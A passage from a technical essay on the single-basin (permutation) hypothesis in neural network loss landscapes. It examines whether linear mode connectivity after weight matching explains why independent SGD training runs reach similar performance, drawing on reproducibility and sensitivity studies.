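Width alone is therefore not enough, because the layers must also respond to few directions, which depends on training. When Ito and colleagues reduced the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again, and both conditions failed. This result needs checking, because a sentence in their appendix reports the opposite effect in very wide networks. Networks trained with the Sophia optimizer were more accurate but had higher barriers, although Ito and colleagues did not tune the training settings for it.

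They also considered a simpler explanation, that wide networks tolerate almost any change to their weights. Moving a wide network in a random direction by as much as the distance to the other trained network hardly affected its accuracy. But a random move also left its features nearly unchanged, while two independently trained networks have quite different features. General tolerance also would not explain why the midpoint network's scores need calibration.

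All these experiments used small image data sets. On CIFAR-100, the barriers also disappeared with enough width, but the networks were only moderately accurate.

### Two reasons for a flat line

Matching and extreme width lead to low barriers in nearly opposite ways. Weight matching makes two networks more alike, and if they became identical, the cross terms would be as large as the other two terms. Extreme width relies on reciprocal orthogonality, which requires the networks to be so different that neither responds to the other's features. Consistent with this, Ito and colleagues found that the active neurons of two wide networks overlapped much more after weight matching.

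A low barrier between very wide networks is therefore weak evidence that they share features or are the same solution up to reordering of neurons. They are in one basin in the sense that the loss is flat along the line between them, at least after calibration, but the midpoint network may contain both of them side by side.

The cross terms can distinguish the two cases. If A's weights produce outputs near zero on B's features, the midpoint acts as an ensemble. If they produce nearly the same outputs as on A's own features, the two networks represent the data similarly.

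Barriers at moderate widths are better evidence for the permutation hypothesis, because neuron order still matters there. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-20 at 8 times the standard width, the barrier was 2.64 with the neurons in their original order and 0.51 after matching. But they did not calibrate the scores, so part of the 2.64 barrier may reflect weak outputs rather than wrong predictions.

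## Does a single basin explain why training runs perform alike?

Two neural networks trained by SGD with different initial weights and batch orders usually perform about equally well, and their losses often fall along nearly identical curves. SGD is noticeably less reliable on some other non-convex problems, such as trajectory planning and recommender systems. Ainsworth and colleagues hoped that linear connectivity would explain why SGD works so reliably on neural networks, and wrote that the single-basin hypothesis, if true, would be a credible explanation.

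Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Minimizing a non-convex function is NP-hard in general, but SGD trains networks successfully again and again. Something must make their loss landscapes easier than the worst case.
2. Every solution has a vast number of equivalent copies with the neurons in different orders, and the seed alone determines which copy a run reaches.
3. After suitable reordering, nearly all solutions lie in one basin that is close to convex.
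4. Descent in a convex basin leads to the same lowest loss from any starting point, so the seed should hardly affect the result.

### Hard problems without bad minima

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it says little about how hard it is to fit a network to ordinary photographs.

A problem can also be hard for reasons unrelated to separate basins. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. These networks can represent parity functions, which output yes when an odd number of certain inputs are on. When the relevant inputs are unknown, gradient descent cannot learn parity in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs. Furman and colleagues nevertheless proved that, for every function such a network can represent,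 each local minimum is a global minimum, provided that no equivalent set of weights is smaller.

Saddle points can cause the difficulty. Near a half-learned parity function with n inputs, moving a short distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2). With 40 inputs and r = 0.1, r^(n/2) is 10⁻²⁰, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

Even if all solutions share a basin, SGD still has to reach it, and the loss along the line between two trained networks doesn't show how SGD got there from their initial weights. On large modern networks, the loss stays high along most of the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones, so the basin apparently does not extend to the initial weights.

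The landscape as a whole cannot be convex either, because of the permutation symmetry. Averaging all the reorderings of a good network gives every neuron in a layer the same weights, so each hidden layer acts like a single neuron. If the loss were convex everywhere, this much weaker network would be at least as good as the original. The hypothesis can therefore apply only within a region that contains one suitably ordered copy of each solution.

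Reordering a network's hidden units divides weight space into as many equivalent regions as there are orderings, and each region has its own copy of a given solution. The huge number of copies therefore doesn't make a solution easier to find. The shape of the loss landscape within one region has to explain why training runs perform alike.

### SGD treats every ordering alike

The claim that the seed picks among equivalent copies follows from the update rule. Let θ be a network's weights and Pθ the same weights after reordering the neurons. Both have the same loss on every batch, L(Pθ) = L(θ). Reordering only relabels the axes of weight space, so it relabels the slope in the same way:

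∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ).

One SGD step of size η from the reordered weights therefore gives

Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = Pθ − ηP∇L(θ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ)),

which is the reordered result of a step from θ. The same holds for every later step. If a run from θ₀ ends at θ₁, a run from Pθ₀ with the same batches ends at Pθ₁. In mathematical terms, SGD commutes with reordering. Momentum, weight decay and Adam preserve this property because they apply the same rule to every weight.

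The initial weights of a layer are usually independent draws from one distribution, so θ₀ and Pθ₀ are equally likely starting points. SGD is therefore equally likely to reach any ordering of a given solution.

The symmetry explains how two runs can have very different weights and the same loss, but it does not imply that there is only one solution to reorder. SGD could find several unrelated families of solutions with different losses and still reach every ordering within a family equally often. Only the shared basin could explain why solutions from different families would have similar losses.

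### Does a zero barrier force equal loss?

If the barrier is exactly zero, the last step of the argument holds for the training loss. Take two local minima, A and a suitably reordered B, and measure the barrier from the chord between their losses. Suppose the barrier is zero but A has the higher loss. Then, for every α above 0,

L(α) ≤ (1 − α)L(0) + αL(1) = L(0) − α(L(0) − L(1)) < L(0).

Then some points arbitrarily close to A have a lower loss, which contradicts the assumption that A is a local minimum, so the two losses must be equal.

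Weight decay changes the argument little. Training then minimizes the sum of the loss and a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty is convex, and reordering the neurons does not affect it, so if the loss has no barrier, neither does the sum. The same proof then shows that the sum is equal for the two networks.

The other common definition measures the barrier from the mean of the two losses. The highest point on the line is at least as high as the worse endpoint, so

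barrier ≥ max(L(0), L(1)) − ½(L(0) + L(1)) = ½|L(0) − L(1)|.

Under this definition, a zero barrier implies equal losses by arithmetic alone, even if neither network is at a minimum of the loss. Ainsworth and colleagues use this definition and apply it only to networks whose losses are already approximately equal. A low barrier in this sense cannot explain why two runs have similar losses, because the definition already requires the losses to be similar.

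Measured barriers are at best close to zero, which considerably weakens the chord argument. Suppose network A has loss 0.5 and network B has loss 0.1. Moving from A toward B, the loss rises to 0.51 at α = 0.02 and then falls linearly to 0.1 at B. A is a local minimum along this line, and the barrier measured from the chord is only 0.018, yet the two networks' losses differ by 0.4. Measured from the mean of the two losses, the barrier is 0.21.

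To limit the difference between the losses, we also need to know how wide A's valley is. If the chord barrier is ε and the loss stays at or above A's for a fraction r of the line, then

L(0) − L(1) ≤ ε/r.

In the example, the loss falls back to 0.5 at α ≈ 0.044, so the limit is about 0.41, just above the true difference. If the valley covered half of the line, the same barrier would limit the difference to 0.036. With the mean definition, the difference is at most twice the barrier. SGD's noisy steps might also carry it over a small bump like the one in the example, but then the noise would be part of the explanation.

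A more serious problem is that the proof applies to the training loss. Many networks reach a training loss close to zero, and the usual losses cannot be negative, so these networks have nearly equal training losses whatever basins they are in. Their similar performance on new data most needs explaining, but a trained network is generally not a local minimum of the test loss. If the test loss rises at a constant rate from one network to the other, the chord barrier is zero even though one network is clearly better.

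### Equal accuracy, different answers

Training runs of a truly convex model are much more alike than those of neural networks. Jordan repeatedly trained a regularized linear model on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy had a standard deviation across runs of less than 0.01 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for the neural networks. The linear model has a single best solution, so all runs converge to the same predictions.

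Neural networks with the same accuracy give different answers on some examples. According to earlier work that Jordan cites, two independently trained networks disagree on about as many examples as each gets wrong. For Jordan's networks, that would be about 5.6 percent of the test images. If such networks share a basin, it must have a wide, nearly flat floor that contains many different functions, rather than a single lowest point.

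Much of the agreement in accuracy comes from averaging over the test pictures. Jordan found that errors on different pictures are almost independent across runs. One picture was classified correctly by 36.2 percent of the networks and another by 60.7 percent. If these events were independent, 21.97 percent of the networks would get both right, and 21.83 percent did. Test accuracy therefore behaves like the average of 10,000 separate coin flips, each with its own bias. If a fraction εᵢ of the runs misclassify picture i, the variance of the accuracy on n pictures is

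(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149.

The coin-flip model doesn't explain why no run has noticeably higher underlying accuracy than the others. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation across runs of 0.033 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.034 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. A theory of why training runs perform alike has to explain why this variation is so small.

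It also has to account for the exceptions:

- After 4 epochs on CIFAR-10 instead of 64, the estimated standard deviation was 0.52 points, about 16 times as large.
- Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimate was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.
- When the ImageNet networks classified sketches instead of photographs, the estimate rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points.

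The first exception fits the single-basin account fairly well, since matching also tends to fail early in training. The sketches show a limit of the account. A basin is a property of the loss on particular data, so a region that is flat for photographs may not be flat for sketches. Networks that share a basin on the training data may therefore perform differently on unusual data.

### Similar runs without a measured basin

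The loss curves of different runs often look alike even early in training, when barriers between the networks remain after matching. Ainsworth and colleagues matched fully connected networks at different stages of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and could not find linear connectivity early on. It emerged only gradually, so a single basin cannot explain why the early parts of the curves agree.

However, these early barriers may appear only because the search missed a good permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues note that Benzing and colleagues connected networks at initialization by using a permutation found at the end of training. Sharma and colleagues found that one permutation worked throughout the training of two VGG-16 networks, even at stages where weight matching failed. These results fit the idea that the seed determines much of the correspondence between neurons before training begins,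 although that correspondence can be found only from the trained weights.

Narrow networks are a more persistent problem for the single-basin explanation. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that training runs of these networks also perform alike, even though a barrier remains between them after matching. Ordinary-width ResNets are reproducible enough for everyday use, but nobody has connected two of them with as low a barrier as between very wide ones. Either they share a basin that the matching algorithms miss, or their similar performance has another cause.

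### The effect of changing one weight

Copies that start with almost identical weights provide a sharper test, because their neurons begin in the same order. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained two networks identically, except that they changed one first-layer weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The networks ended up substantially different. Changing a different weight in each run produced about as much variation as changing the initial weights or the batch order. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed the extreme sensitivity, but found that the result depends on the length of training.

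*The Butterfly Effect* measured the barriers that such changes create. Altıntaş, Kwok and their co-workers trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same batches, the same image changes and deterministic arithmetic. Without any perturbation, the two networks in a pair came out identical. The researchers then changed the weights of one copy at a chosen time:

- **At the start:** A change of 0.01 percent of the size of the initial weights led to a large barrier at the end of training. Changing a single weight out of about a million was enough, although the change was smaller than ordinary hardware noise.
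- **After 0.5 percent of training:** The same changes produced much lower barriers.
- **After half of training:** Only very large changes, 10 percent of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

All the networks had test accuracies between 88 and 90 percent. A shallower, wider network with a slower increase in the learning rate was more stable, but a change at the start still led to a barrier.

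This result counts against the single-basin explanation. The two copies begin with the same neurons in the same order, so the seed does not give them different orderings. If different orderings were the only source of barriers, the copies should end in the same basin without any matching. But they reach similar accuracy with a barrier between them that matching does not remove.

The result does not refute the conjecture, which covers only sufficiently wide networks. These ResNets had about a million weights and were far narrower than those for which matching had removed the barrier completely. The copies may already be about as well aligned as two networks of this width can be, in which case the barrier between them would resemble the one that remains between independent networks after matching.

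Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, proposed a reason for the sensitivity. They use "basin" differently, to mean the set of starting points from which training leads to a given outcome. They argue that these sets are "riddled", meaning that every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. If so, controlling the initial weights more precisely would hardly make the outcome more predictable. Pace (2026) reports in *L'Intelligenza artificiale è imprevedibile per una ragione matematica* that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study, which Gong led.

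Ly and Gong's main example is VGG-12 trained on MNIST with half of the labels corrupted. Training drove some neurons in the last hidden layer to zero, and they classified the outcomes by which neurons these were. A grid of 255 by 255 starting points led to 1,772 different outcomes. When they flipped the last bit of a weight, the outcome changed in 47.7 percent of cases. Reducing the initial difference over ten orders of magnitude did not make a different outcome less likely. They trained about 500,000 networks in all and found the same pattern with other architectures and with clean labels.

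The count of 1,772 outcomes is weak evidence for or against the single-basin hypothesis, because some of them may be reorderings of one another. A network that loses its third neuron can be equivalent to one that loses its seventh. But reordering neurons cannot change a network's predictions, and pairs of networks from nearly identical starting points disagreed on about 2.9 percent of inputs, however small the initial difference was. Permutation therefore does not explain all the variation. These networks could still share a low-loss basin, since linearly connected networks can also disagree on individual examples.

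Permutation symmetry may cause some of this sensitivity. If two neurons have identical weights, exact gradient descent keeps them identical. The set of networks in which two neurons match can attract nearby runs, but it can also contain unstable points from which runs escape to other outcomes. Ly and Gong showed this in a network with two hidden neurons and a high learning rate. At every scale they examined, starting points that led to identical neurons were mixed with starting points that led to opposite neurons.

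Step size also matters. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves, in a simpler setting, that training becomes chaotic when the steps are almost too large for convergence, while smaller steps give stable results. Ly and Gong likewise found that lower learning rates made outcomes reproducible but usually worsened training performance.

In exact arithmetic, reordering a network's units before SGD training gives the same result as reordering them afterward. On a computer, training the reordered network may add the same numbers in a different order and round the sums differently. Because training is sensitive to small changes, the original and reordered networks could reach solutions that differ by more than the reordering. On average, these rounding differences should still favor no particular ordering.

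### Other reasons for similar results

Several other explanations do not require a single basin. One is that there are many basins with nearly the same minimum loss. In the smallest linear network of Arditi and colleagues, for example, the seed determines which of two separate basins training reaches but does not affect performance.

The theorem of Furman and colleagues also concerns loss values. It shows that certain minima have equally low loss, but not that they lie in one basin. For practical networks, the physics argument that poor minima are rare likewise suggests that minima can have similar loss without sharing a basin. Equal training loss is thus fairly easy to explain without linear connectivity. Equal performance on new data is harder to explain, because a basin's depth on the training data does not determine how well its networks generalize.

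Large width is another possible explanation. Huang and Deng compare a very wide network to a physical system with so many particles that random fluctuations vanish. If a network's output is an average over N nearly independent neurons, its random variation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. With 10,000 neurons, it is about 1 percent of the variation of a single neuron. In another wide limit, the features hardly change during training, so the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Its training problem is then nearly convex for a convex loss such as squared error, even without reordering neurons.

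The averaging account can explain why loss curves are similar even early in training, which a basin that forms late cannot. Taken to its limit, however, it wrongly predicts that the networks will give nearly identical answers to every input. It also doesn't explain why runs of fairly narrow networks are so alike.

Similar performance and linear connectivity may both result from averaging over many neurons, in which case the low barrier would not be why the networks perform alike. In the mean-field theorem of Ferbach and colleagues, the neurons are nearly independent, which makes two wide networks compute almost the same function and gives each neuron a close match in the other network. Very wide networks can even be linearly connected without reordering their neurons.

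SGD may also favor flat minima. According to Huang and Deng, these occupy more of weight space than sharp minima, and SGD's noise tends to drive training out of sharp minima and toward flat ones. Different seeds could then lead to separate basins whose networks generalize about equally well. Flatness is hard to define, though, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the measured curvature without changing the function.

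Jordan's experiments suggest that such a preference depends on the training settings. Doubling the learning rate from 0.5, where accuracy was highest, raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in accuracy on new pictures grew about fivefold. The architecture and data were the same, so similar performance must depend partly on how SGD moves through the landscape.

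This preference does not necessarily conflict with the single-basin hypothesis. The earlier example of two networks that no permutation connects shows that the hypothesis also depends on SGD favoring solutions that a permutation can connect. It therefore replaces the question of why runs perform alike with the question of why SGD favors those solutions. That may be progress, because researchers can measure the barriers between solutions and study how training affects them.

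### How defenders can reply

The most common defense is that the search for permutations is imperfect, and the early-training results show that weight matching does miss good ones.

The reply is less convincing for the copies that differed in a single weight. *The Butterfly Effect* points out that weight matching usually lowers the barrier between independent networks at least somewhat, even when better methods exist, but it did not help these copies at all. The researchers also compared the networks' internal responses using a measure that ignores neuron order, and found that networks with higher barriers between them tended to respond more differently. The researchers concluded that the instability produces real functional differences, but could not rule out that a better permutation exists.

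Defenders can also appeal to a broader class of symmetries. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that the layers of two trained networks are related by more general linear transformations, which become permutations only at infinite width. Rotating the residual stream removed barriers that permutations had left between small vision transformers, which partly supports this idea. An ordinary ReLU layer has no such rotational symmetry, and its known continuous symmetry is rescaling, so broader symmetries are a less promising explanation for the barriers between narrow ResNets.

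A third possible reply is to limit the claim to wide networks and treat the similar performance of narrow ones across training runs as a separate problem. This is consistent with the formal conjecture, but it makes the explanation much less appealing, because researchers were originally puzzled by the reliability of networks of ordinary width.

A more direct test would be to train many networks at a range of widths and learning rates, then measure the barrier after the best available matching and the spread in true quality by Jordan's method in each setting. Among networks of the same width, the spread should still shrink with the barrier if a shared basin makes runs perform alike, but this relationship should largely disappear if width is the common cause.
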